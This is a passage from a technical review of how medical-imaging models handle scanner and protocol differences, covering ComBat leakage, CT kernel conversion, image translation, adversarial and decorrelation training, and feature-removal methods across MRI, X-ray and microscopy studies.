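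PrettYharmonize avoids leakage of the test answers, but it uses the site, so its high scores on linked data could still depend on the link between site and answer. However, when Nieto and colleagues tested it on simulated data in which only the site predicted the answer, its accuracy was 52–59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model without correction scored 75–83%. None of these tests used a site missing from training.

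Saqib and Horovitz found an even larger effect of leakage in Parkinson's disease. When they gave ComBat the diagnoses, their best classifier had a test AUC of 0.902, even though they estimated ComBat's parameters from the training data only. Without the diagnoses, the best classifier's AUC was 0.550 when they fitted ComBat to all the data and 0.500 when they fitted it to the training data. Without ComBat, it was 0.438. These classifiers also differed in type and in the measurements they used. With 71 test scans, each of the three lower AUCs could be off by about 0.14, so they don't show whether ComBat helped, but the gap between them and 0.902 is far too large to be chance.

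Results from one PPMI scanner show how misleading the leak can be. A classifier trained only on that scanner's 28 people had an AUC of 0.49. When ComBat used the diagnoses, the classifier trained on all scanners perfectly separated that scanner's patients from its volunteers in validation.

Fitting ComBat to all the scans before splitting them is a separate error, even if the diagnosis is left out of the covariate matrix X. The test scans then influence the correction that researchers later evaluate on those same scans. Saqib and Horovitz cite an earlier Parkinson's study that did this, in which ComBat raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.77. Some of that gain may not carry over to new patients.

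In a valid test, researchers estimate every part of the correction from the training data, then apply it to the test scans without using their diagnoses. Standard ComBat can't correct scans from a scanner that was not in the training data, because it has no g or d for that scanner. A hospital could first scan a few dozen people on the new machine, use their scans to estimate g and d, and test the model on other patients. Those first few dozen people need to resemble the training population, or ComBat will treat differences in health as differences between scanners. Neuroharmony avoids the extra scans by predicting the correction from a scan's quality measures, such as noise, contrast and blur.

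Researchers can check whether harmonization leaks diagnoses into the data by shuffling the diagnoses before harmonization and repeating the whole analysis. The AUC should then be about 0.5. A clearly higher AUC means that harmonization has leaked the shuffled diagnoses into the data.

### Converting CT kernels

CT offers an unusually clear case for changing the image itself, because the kernel is a known step in the reconstruction. With filtered back-projection, a change from a sharp to a soft kernel is a multiplication at each spatial frequency:

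```
Q_soft(f, θ) = Q_sharp(f, θ) · W_soft(f) / W_sharp(f)
```

Suppose that at some high frequency the sharp kernel's window keeps 80% of the signal and the soft one keeps 5%. Converting from sharp to soft divides that component by 16, while the reverse multiplies it by 16, along with any noise or rounding error added after reconstruction. Where the soft window is zero, the detail is gone and software can only guess at it. Converting to the softer kernel is therefore safer, and in the earlier emphysema example it would remove nearly all of the healthy lung's false reading.

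Manufacturers rarely publish their filter curves, and iterative and deep-learning reconstruction don't follow this formula. Researchers therefore train networks on pairs of images reconstructed from the same raw data with different kernels. The pairs line up exactly, so the network can learn the conversion voxel by voxel. In 2019, Choe and colleagues reported that such a network made texture measurements of lung nodules more reproducible between kernels. More reproducible measurements could improve diagnosis, but showing this would require a test on patients with known outcomes. Softening every scan could blur the fine lines that indicate early scarring of the lung.

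### Translating MRI scans from one scanner to another

MRI offers no such exact pairs, so a few projects have used travelling subjects. DeepHarmony, for example, was trained on scans of 12 people, each imaged under two protocols. Yang and colleagues report that it substantially reduced differences in brain volume between protocols in people with multiple sclerosis.

Most methods have to learn from scans of different people. *CycleGAN*, one of the earliest, trains one network, F, to convert scans from scanner A to the style of scanner B, and another, G, to convert them back. It minimizes

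```
realism(F(x)) + realism(G(y)) + λ · ( |G(F(x)) − x| + |F(G(y)) − y| )
```

where x is a scan from A and y is a scan from B. The realism terms come from further networks that try to tell converted scans from real ones. The last part penalizes scans that change on a round trip. A separate pair of converters is needed for every pair of scanners, so ten scanners would require 45 pairs. Newer designs convert scans from many sites to one reference style, or separate each scan into a map of anatomy and a code for its appearance.

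The realism terms can make the network add or remove signs of disease. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients on scanner A have a tumour, but only 5 of every 100 on scanner B. For 100 converted scans from A to look like a typical set from B, the network would have to erase 35 of the 40 tumours. Converting scans from B to A, it would have to add tumours. The round-trip penalty discourages this, but a network can leave a faint trace in the image and use it to restore the tumour on the way back. Cohen, Luck and Honari showed in 2018 that translation networks trained on unbalanced sets of brain scans can remove or add tumours. Yang and colleagues warn that such changes are hard to detect with existing measures of image quality.

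### Does translation improve diagnosis?

*Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* tested translation on several practical tasks. Avci and colleagues trained a network to separate anatomy from contrast, using the settings in the image headers as a guide. They trained Alzheimer's classifiers on Siemens scans and tested them on GE scans. Balanced accuracy was 0.65 with the anatomy maps and 0.60 with the original scans, but the difference was not statistically significant. On Siemens scans, the maps improved performance by about 12%, which was significant. If the main benefit came from removing scanner differences, the gain should have been larger on the GE scans. The maps may have helped for another reason, such as giving the classifier a simpler image to learn from.

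On the travelling subjects of ON-Harmony, the method reduced accuracy in identifying the site from 0.79 to 0.42 but did not improve age prediction, with an average error of 8.9 years compared with 8.8.

Avci and colleagues also tested whether translation preserved small white-matter lesions. They trained a network to outline lesions on scans from one of three centres, then ran it on scans from the other two, with and without translation. Their own method generally kept or improved the Dice score compared with untranslated scans. Two competing methods, HACA3 and TUMSyn, substantially lowered it at several centres because they handled the unfamiliar contrast poorly.

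X-ray translation has had a similar mix of gains and risks. Zarei, Abadi and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual Imaging-Guided Harmonization of Chest X-rays Using a Generative Adversarial Neural Network*, trained a network on simulated X-rays, for which they knew how each image would look without noise or vendor processing. On a physical phantom, variability in chest-specific measures of image quality fell from 0.255 to 0.026. On NIH X-rays, a disease classifier trained and tested on converted images was more accurate than one that used the originals. The gains were consistent for conditions of the heart and the lining around the lungs, but the effects on findings that depend on lung texture varied with the task.

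That pattern is plausible because a network that removes noise can also remove fine signs of disease, while the outline of the heart is easier to preserve. But the NIH images come from one institution, so the improvement doesn't show how well the classifier would work at a new hospital.

A stricter test would train a classifier on one scanner and run it on both the original and translated scans of patients from another. It should report sensitivity and false alarms separately, because erased lesions lower sensitivity and invented lesions raise false alarms, and a single accuracy figure could hide both. Experts also need to compare the lesions before and after translation, and hospitals should keep the original scans for the radiologist.

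## Training models to ignore the scanner

Developers can make a model's predictions depend less on scanner and protocol differences, instead of harmonizing the scans to reduce them. They can select the training data differently, vary the images during training, penalize features that reveal the scanner, or remove such features from the network after training.

### Choosing the training data

The most direct remedy is to break the link between scanner and disease in the training data. A developer can sample or weight the images so that every scanner contributes the same proportion of diseased patients:

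```
weight = P(scanner) · P(diagnosis) / P(scanner and diagnosis)
```

In the earlier 80/20 example with 1,000 patients, half of them diseased, giving patients who fit the pattern a weight of 0.625 and the exceptions a weight of 2.5 makes the scanner term zero. This reduces precision, because the weighted data are only about as informative as 640 equally weighted patients. With a 95/5 split, that number falls to 190. If each machine scanned only one class, there are no exceptions to weight, so the method can't be used.

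Another way to balance a training set is to include equal numbers of images from each manufacturer. Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, built one of their training sets this way, from Hologic, GE and Siemens mammograms. This gives the model experience of every manufacturer, but if disease rates differ between the manufacturers' images, the model can still use the manufacturer as a shortcut to predict disease.

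Adding more scanners often helps, though it is hard to separate the effect of scanner variety from that of more training data. *Analysis of domain shift in whole prostate gland zonal and lesions segmentation* trained models on prostate MRI from 14 institutions and three manufacturers, along with three public datasets. On data from other institutions and manufacturers, these models outlined the prostate and its lesions better than models trained at one institution on one manufacturer's scans, but the varied training set was also large. *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system*, from 2023, describes an earlier experiment in which adding 204 examinations from a second institution to 806 from the first brought no improvement. In that experiment, the number of training examinations mattered more than the variety of scanners. All the scanners came from one vendor, so the experiment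 provides little evidence about how models perform on another vendor's scanners.

Labelled images from the target scanner are more reliably useful. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) studied white blood cells photographed with four microscope systems. They fine-tuned a general-purpose encoder on one system's images, then trained a classifier on its features using only images from a fourth, separate source, Acevedo. They measured performance with macro-F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct and averages the result over cell types. Fine-tuning on images from the Matek system raised macro-F1 by 0.317 on Matek and 0.189 on another system, MLL23.

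Some of that gain came from learning about blood cells in general. To estimate the rest, Sharma and Tapadiva subtracted the average gain from fine-tuning on the other systems. The remaining gain was 0.128 for Matek, 0.121 for MLL23 and 0.059 for the third system, Raabin.

### Varying the images during training

*Augmentation* applies random changes to the training images, such as blur, noise, shading or a different contrast curve, and keeps the labels the same. If sharpness varies at random, it no longer predicts the diagnosis. The method protects only against changes that the developer simulates. A blur strong enough to hide differences between scanners may also hide a fine fracture.

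SynthSeg, which Billot and colleagues published in 2023, takes this idea much further. It outlines brain structures in MRI scans of any contrast, and its training images are synthetic. The software starts from a map that labels each voxel by structure, deforms the map, and then invents an image:

```
1. For each structure k, draw a random brightness μ(k) and spread σ(k)
2. Give each voxel in structure k the value μ(k) + σ(k)·ε, with ε from a standard bell curve
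3. Multiply by smooth random shading
4. Blur and resample to a random resolution, then add noise
```

White matter may be brighter than grey matter in one synthetic image and darker in the next, so the network has to rely on shape and position. Because each structure gets its own random brightness, the training covers changes that a single contrast curve can't reproduce, such as a move from 1.5 T to 3 T. The approach suits outlining because the map used to generate each image already contains the correct outlines. It is harder to use for diagnosis, because a lesion that isn't in the map won't appear in the image, and a disease that shows up as a subtle change in brightness is lost when the brightness is random.

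Another option is to show the network the same image in several styles. *Domain Generalization for Mammographic Image Analysis with Contrastive Learning* (2023) trains a network to produce similar features for mammograms that differ in vendor style. This avoids the likely weakness of BrainIAC's training, in which both copies of a scan keep the same scanner signature. The researchers trained the network on mammograms from Asian women, and their method outperformed four alternatives on two public datasets from Western women. Both the equipment and the population changed between training and testing, so the gain can't be credited to scanner robustness alone.

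Simpler image preparation can work as well as more elaborate methods, or better. *BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (2026) tested breast-density classifiers on two external datasets. Matching the brightness histogram of the breast, excluding the background, significantly outperformed both MixStyle, which mixes the averages and spreads of different images' features during training, and a method that altered the images' spatial frequencies. However, density is closely tied to overall brightness, so the ranking might differ for cancer.

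### Adversarial training

Augmentation needs a list of the ways in which scanners differ. Adversarial training needs only a label that says which scanner produced each image. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete described a version for brain MRI in 2021, with three connected parts: an encoder, a task classifier that predicts the outcome from the encoder's features, and a scanner classifier that predicts the scanner from the same features. The encoder's loss has two parts:

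```
encoder loss = task error + β · confusion
confusion    = −(1/K) · Σ log p(k)
```

K is the number of scanners, p(k) is the probability the scanner classifier gives scanner k, and β is the weight on confusion. With two scanners, confusion is 2.31 if the classifier is 99% sure of one of them, and falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the classifier gives each scanner 50%.

Training alternates between three steps. The first trains the encoder and the task classifier on the task. The second keeps the encoder fixed and trains the scanner classifier, because a weak classifier could fail even when the encoder's features still identify the scanner. The third adjusts the encoder to reduce the confusion loss, which pushes the scanner classifier's output toward 50% for each of two scanners. This target is safer than rewarding wrong answers, because a classifier that always picks the wrong scanner still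 separates the two perfectly.

*Domain Adversarial RetinaNet as a Reference Algorithm* (2021) applied adversarial training to the detection of dividing cells on tissue slides. This improved results mainly on scanners that were not in the training data, while results on the familiar scanners stayed similar. The network served as an out-of-competition reference in a public challenge and outperformed 13 of the 17 submitted algorithms.

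*Domain generalization* methods use data from several known scanners to prepare a model for an unknown one. *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a more recent study from the *Journal of Imaging Informatics in Medicine* that tested six such methods by leaving out one domain at a time. For grading the aggressiveness of prostate cancer on MRI, ordinary training gave an average AUC of 0.613 on the domains left out. The best method, Fish, reached 0.678, a statistically significant gain. Fish favours changes to the network that reduce the error on several domains at once over changes that help on only one.

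Breast-density classification on mammograms improved similarly. According to Yesil, a gap between familiar and unfamiliar domains remained despite these gains, and an AUC of 0.678 is still modest for clinical use. Picking the best of six methods by test-domain score also makes the gain look somewhat larger than a developer should expect on a new scanner.

### When disease rates differ by scanner

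Penalizing scanner information can lower accuracy if sicker patients tend to be scanned on particular machines. Suppose 100 people are scanned on scanner A, 80 of them diseased, and 100 on scanner B, 20 of them diseased, and the images show the disease perfectly. A model whose yes-or-no predictions are independent of the scanner has to flag the same number of people on both machines. If it flags 50 on each, it misses at least 30 diseased people on A and raises at least 30 false alarms on B, so it is wrong for at least 60 of the 200. No other number gives fewer errors. The independence requirement therefore limits accuracy to 70%, even though the images would otherwise allow 100%.

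The solution is to compare scanners only among people with the same diagnosis:

```
independent of the scanner:                  P(score | A) = P(score | B)
independent of the scanner given diagnosis:  P(score | A, diagnosis) = P(score | B, diagnosis)
```

The table shows how the two requirements treat a perfect model and a model that recognizes only the scanner.

| People flagged on A / on B | Perfect model | Model that recognizes only the scanner |
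|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80% / 20% | 100% / 0% |
| Diseased people | 100% / 100% | 100% / 0% |
| Healthy people | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The first requirement rejects both models. The second accepts the perfect model and rejects the shortcut. In adversarial training, a developer can apply it by running a separate scanner classifier for each diagnosis. A *decorrelation penalty* does the same without a second network:

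```
loss = task error + λ · [ corr(score, scanner)² among the healthy
                        + corr(score, scanner)² among the diseased ]
```

This use of the diagnosis is safer than giving it to ComBat, because the penalty needs it only during training and never alters a test patient's data. But correlation measures only differences in averages, so scores that are more spread out on one scanner can escape the penalty. If each scanner examined only one class, there are no patients with the same diagnosis to compare across scanners. And if scanner A's patients are more severely ill than scanner B's, the penalty will suppress real signs of severity, because a label of diseased or healthy doesn't account for that difference.

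Sharma and Tapadiva tested a similar idea on new microscope systems. Suppose a feature averages 2 for neutrophils, the most common white blood cells, and 0 for other cells, and a new microscope adds 1 to every value. The training set is half neutrophils, so its average is 1. A new batch with 80% neutrophils averages 2.6. Matching the batch average to the training average would subtract 1.6 from every value, which is 0.6 too much. Averaging the neutrophils and the other cells separately gives 3 and 1, whose midpoint is 2. That is 1 above the training average, so the correction is 1, the amount the microscope added.

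True labels are unavailable for new images, so Sharma and Tapadiva used the classifier's own predictions to form the groups. They tested 15 encoders in 18 combinations of microscope system and cell mix. The ordinary correction lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 and 0.08 for two mixes dominated by neutrophils. The version balanced by predicted cell type raised the average macro-F1 across encoders in all 18 combinations, by 0.059 overall. It lowered macro-F1 in 29 of the 270 individual encoder results, mostly with the most uneven mixes.

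A drop in internal accuracy after such training can mean that the training worked, because a model that has lost a shortcut should score lower where the shortcut helped. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, describes this trade-off in a study of voice recordings. The model may also have lost real disease signal, and only a test at a centre with a different link between scanner and disease can distinguish the two causes.

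### Learning from the image header

Adversarial methods treat the scanner as a nuisance. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* instead trains a network to recognize acquisition settings, so that a second network can separate them from anatomy. Avci and colleagues used 169,634 brain MRI volumes from 40,005 people at two London hospital trusts. The headers contained 21,660 combinations of settings. The researchers merged combinations with similar timings, which left 1,415 groups, and turned each header into a sentence. They then trained an image encoder and a text encoder together with this loss for each item i:

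```
loss(i) = − average over p of  log [ exp(z(i)·z(p)/τ) / Σ exp(z(i)·z(a)/τ) ]
```

Each z is a list of features scaled to length 1. The index p runs over the items in the same settings group as i, a runs over every item in the training batch except i, and τ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Two scans from the same group can show different people, so the encoder lowers its loss by representing the settings and discarding the anatomy. The second network uses these features to split each scan into a contrast code and an anatomical map.

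The maps reduced how much the measured volumes of brain tissues and fluid varied across different sequences from the same session, from 28% of their average on the original images to 16%. But the maps' advantage in classifying Alzheimer's disease on another manufacturer's scans was not statistically significant.

Avci and colleagues acknowledge that the method only partly separates disease from acquisition. This may be because hospitals choose protocols to suit the suspected disease. If most scans with a certain protocol show tumours, tumour features help to identify that protocol and can end up in the contrast code. The method also depends on accurate headers. When the researchers corrupted half of the test headers, they could detect severe errors from the mismatch between image and header (AUCs of 0.976 to 0.997), but subtle errors in some fields were harder to detect.

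### Removing the site from finished features

Many developers use a frozen encoder, so they cannot change how it learns, but they can still edit its features. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) trains a linear classifier to identify the site from these features, removes the directions in feature space that the classifier uses, and repeats the process on what is left.

Rahbar, whose controls showed that even an untrained encoder preserves site information, tested INLP on the encoder pretrained on brain MRI. At the deepest stage, INLP reduced the chance-corrected site score from 0.94 to 0.07. Balanced accuracy for predicting sex at sites left out of training rose from 0.580 to 0.626, but the gain was not statistically significant. For autism, ComBat did better than INLP. Rahbar attributes this to ComBat preserving the diagnosis during the adjustment, but that step may have leaked diagnostic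 information into the adjusted data.

Removing the site directions had a much larger effect on a network that outlines brain structures. Rahbar attached a decoder to the frozen encoder and trained it on two sites. Without any correction, the network reached a Dice score of 0.84 on sites left out of training. Removing the site directions at the deepest stage made no difference, but removing them at all five stages cut the score to 0.18. The score for the hippocampus fell from 0.83 to almost zero, while the score for cerebral white matter fell only from 0.89 to 0.79.

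Removing the same number of random directions left the overall score at 0.83, so the damage came from the specific directions INLP removed. Rahbar concludes that these directions carry information about both site and anatomy. However, the decoder was trained on unedited features, and retraining it on the edited ones might have recovered some of the loss.

### Why transfer failed across 17 brain MRI datasets

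Luu and Tuchinov asked whether site information makes frozen features fail on new data. They sampled 4,167 volumes from 17 public adult brain datasets covering tumours, multiple sclerosis, stroke, epilepsy, neurodegenerative disease and healthy people. They compared eight *representations*, each a way of turning a scan into a list of features. Seven came from frozen networks, and the eighth was a set of 26 simple measures of brightness, sharpness and voxel size.

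Disease labels barely overlapped between datasets, so the main task was to recognize the MRI sequence. The four sequences were T1-weighted, T1-weighted with a contrast agent, T2-weighted, and FLAIR, which darkens fluid. Luu and Tuchinov trained a linear probe on 16 datasets and tested it on the seventeenth, repeating this for each dataset. The table gives balanced accuracy. The last two columns are averages over the ten datasets with more than one sequence. Random guessing would score 0.06 for identifying the dataset and 0.25 for identifying one of four sequences.

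| Representation (pretraining) | Identifies the dataset | Sequence, within one dataset | Sequence, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple measures (none) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Untrained network (none) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| MedicalNet (outlining, MRI and CT) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| SwinUNETR (CT) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| BrainIAC (brain MRI) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| BrainFM (brain MRI with synthetic contrast) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
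| 3DINO (MRI, CT and PET of many organs) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| SAM-Med3D (CT and MRI of many organs) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

3DINO was the best both at identifying which dataset a scan came from and at recognizing the MRI sequence in a new dataset. Retaining strong information about the dataset therefore doesn't by itself prevent a model from transferring to new data. BrainFM's synthetic contrast gave it no significant advantage over the untrained network.

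Luu and Tuchinov then tested two other explanations for why a probe fails on a new dataset, a shifted centre and a change in the direction that separates T1 from T2. Features with only two numbers can illustrate both. In one dataset, T1 scans average (1, 0) and T2 scans (−1, 0), so a probe learns that a positive first number means T1. In a second, the averages are (6, 5) and (4, 5). The probe labels everything T1, but subtracting the dataset's centre, (5, 5), fixes the problem. In a third, the averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The centre is already at zero, and the probe still fails because the T1 and T2 averages differ only in the second number.

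The *centring tests* look for the kind of shift in the second dataset. One version subtracts the average of all a dataset's features. The other subtracts the midpoint of its sequence averages, which requires labels but isn't affected by the mix of sequences. The *direction-consistency score* looks for the problem in the third dataset:

```
offset(d, m)   = average features of sequence m in dataset d − midpoint of d's sequence averages
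consistency(h) = average over m of  cos[ offset(h, m), mean offset of m in the training datasets ]
```

Here h is the dataset left out of training, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two directions. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Neither centring test significantly changed the results for any representation. Consistency correlated with transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.60 over 110 combinations of representation and dataset. Some correlation is expected because the consistency score uses labels from the new dataset, but a version calculated only from the training datasets also predicted which representations would transfer best, with a rank correlation of 0.69. BrainIAC was an exception. It transferred poorly even though its consistency (0.46) was close to 3DINO's (0.45). Its sequence offsets pointed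 in similar directions but were small compared with the variation among scans of the same sequence.

The centring tests may understate the role of shifts. Seven datasets, with 38% of the volumes, contain only one sequence each, and in six of them that sequence is T1. Centring a T1-only dataset moves its T1 average to zero. This removes what distinguishes T1 from other sequences and could confuse a probe trained on that dataset. The consistency score avoids this problem by using only datasets with several sequences.

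### Four removal methods, no gain for sequence

Luu and Tuchinov also tried to remove the dataset information, using four methods. Besides INLP, they used LEACE, which removes all linear information about the dataset in one step while changing the features as little as possible, and CORAL, which matches each dataset's averages and correlations to those of the training data. For the fourth method, they trained a small adversarial network on the frozen features. The table shows balanced accuracy for predicting the sequence in new datasets.

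| Representation | Before | INLP | LEACE | CORAL | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple measures | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Untrained network | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| MedicalNet | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| SwinUNETR | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| BrainIAC | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| BrainFM | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 3DINO | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
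| SAM-Med3D | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

None of the 32 combinations significantly improved the results, and seven made them significantly worse. Scaling MedicalNet's input by brightness percentiles instead of z-scores helped more than any of the combinations, raising its accuracy from 0.44 to 0.60.

Even when the methods removed the information that identifies the dataset, they failed because they also removed information about the sequence. For the seven networks, LEACE cut accuracy in identifying the dataset from 0.84–0.95 to 0.03–0.26. It also cut accuracy in recognizing the sequence within the training datasets by 0.14 to 0.24, whereas removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 0.05. Luu and Tuchinov explain that if T1 and T2 differ along a separate direction in each dataset, those directions help to identify the dataset, so removing them also removes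 information about the sequence. A second explanation is that some datasets contain only one sequence. When a dataset contains only T1 scans, dataset and sequence are linked, so removing dataset information without regard to the sequence label discards real information about the sequence, just as removing scanner information discards real information about disease when disease rates differ between scanners.

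These results concern MRI sequence, not disease. The sequence is an acquisition setting, so a method that removes acquisition differences is especially likely to damage information about it. A tumour or a shrunken hippocampus might be easier to separate from the scanner's effects.

The second label, sex, is a property of the patient. Across ten datasets with 2,186 volumes, balanced accuracy for predicting sex on a new dataset was only 0.51 to 0.69, where guessing gives 0.50. Correction helped one representation, the simple measures. Centring raised their accuracy from 0.51 to 0.61 and CORAL raised it to 0.65, so part of their failure was due to a shift between datasets. LEACE helped none of the representations.

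### Why slides and blood cells look easier to correct

Studies of microscope images describe a simpler kind of scanner effect. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) used tissue slides scanned on seven machines. They plotted one encoder's features for 225 small image tiles in two dimensions, separately for each scanner. The clouds of points had similar shapes in different positions, as they would if each scanner added a constant offset. But a two-dimensional plot can hide differences in the encoder's other dimensions.

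Filiot and colleagues argue that correcting the features removes only part of the scanner effect and that the encoder itself has to change. They fine-tuned ten encoders and scored them on a robustness index, which measures whether images with similar features share the same biology or merely the same medical centre. The average score rose from 0.72 to 0.87, where 1 is best, and average performance on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. The index doesn't directly measure diagnosis on an unfamiliar scanner. The researchers work for Waiv, which released two of the fine-tuned models.

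In the blood-cell study, the largest measurable difference between microscope systems was also in the features' averages. When Sharma and Tapadiva removed the three feature directions that best separated the systems, macro-F1 rose by 0.063 on the other systems and did not fall on the original one.

Several differences could explain why removal helped there and failed for MRI sequence. The pathology plot compared the same tissue on every scanner, whereas the 17 MRI datasets differed in people, diseases and image preparation. This can't be the whole explanation, because the blood-cell images also came from different patients. Physics may also matter. A slide scanner mostly changes the colour and sharpness of the whole image, while changing MRI settings affects each tissue according to its T1 and T2. This could alter the directions that separate tissues or sequences. The labels also differed,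 since cell type is a property of the cell and MRI sequence is a machine setting.

The contrast between the two fields may also be smaller than it seems. Classifiers trained on Acevedo scored at least 0.98 on images from that source but averaged about 0.47 on the other three. Even with the true cell types, which a hospital wouldn't have, the balanced correction raised macro-F1 by only 0.098. A constant offset therefore probably doesn't explain most of the loss on blood cells.
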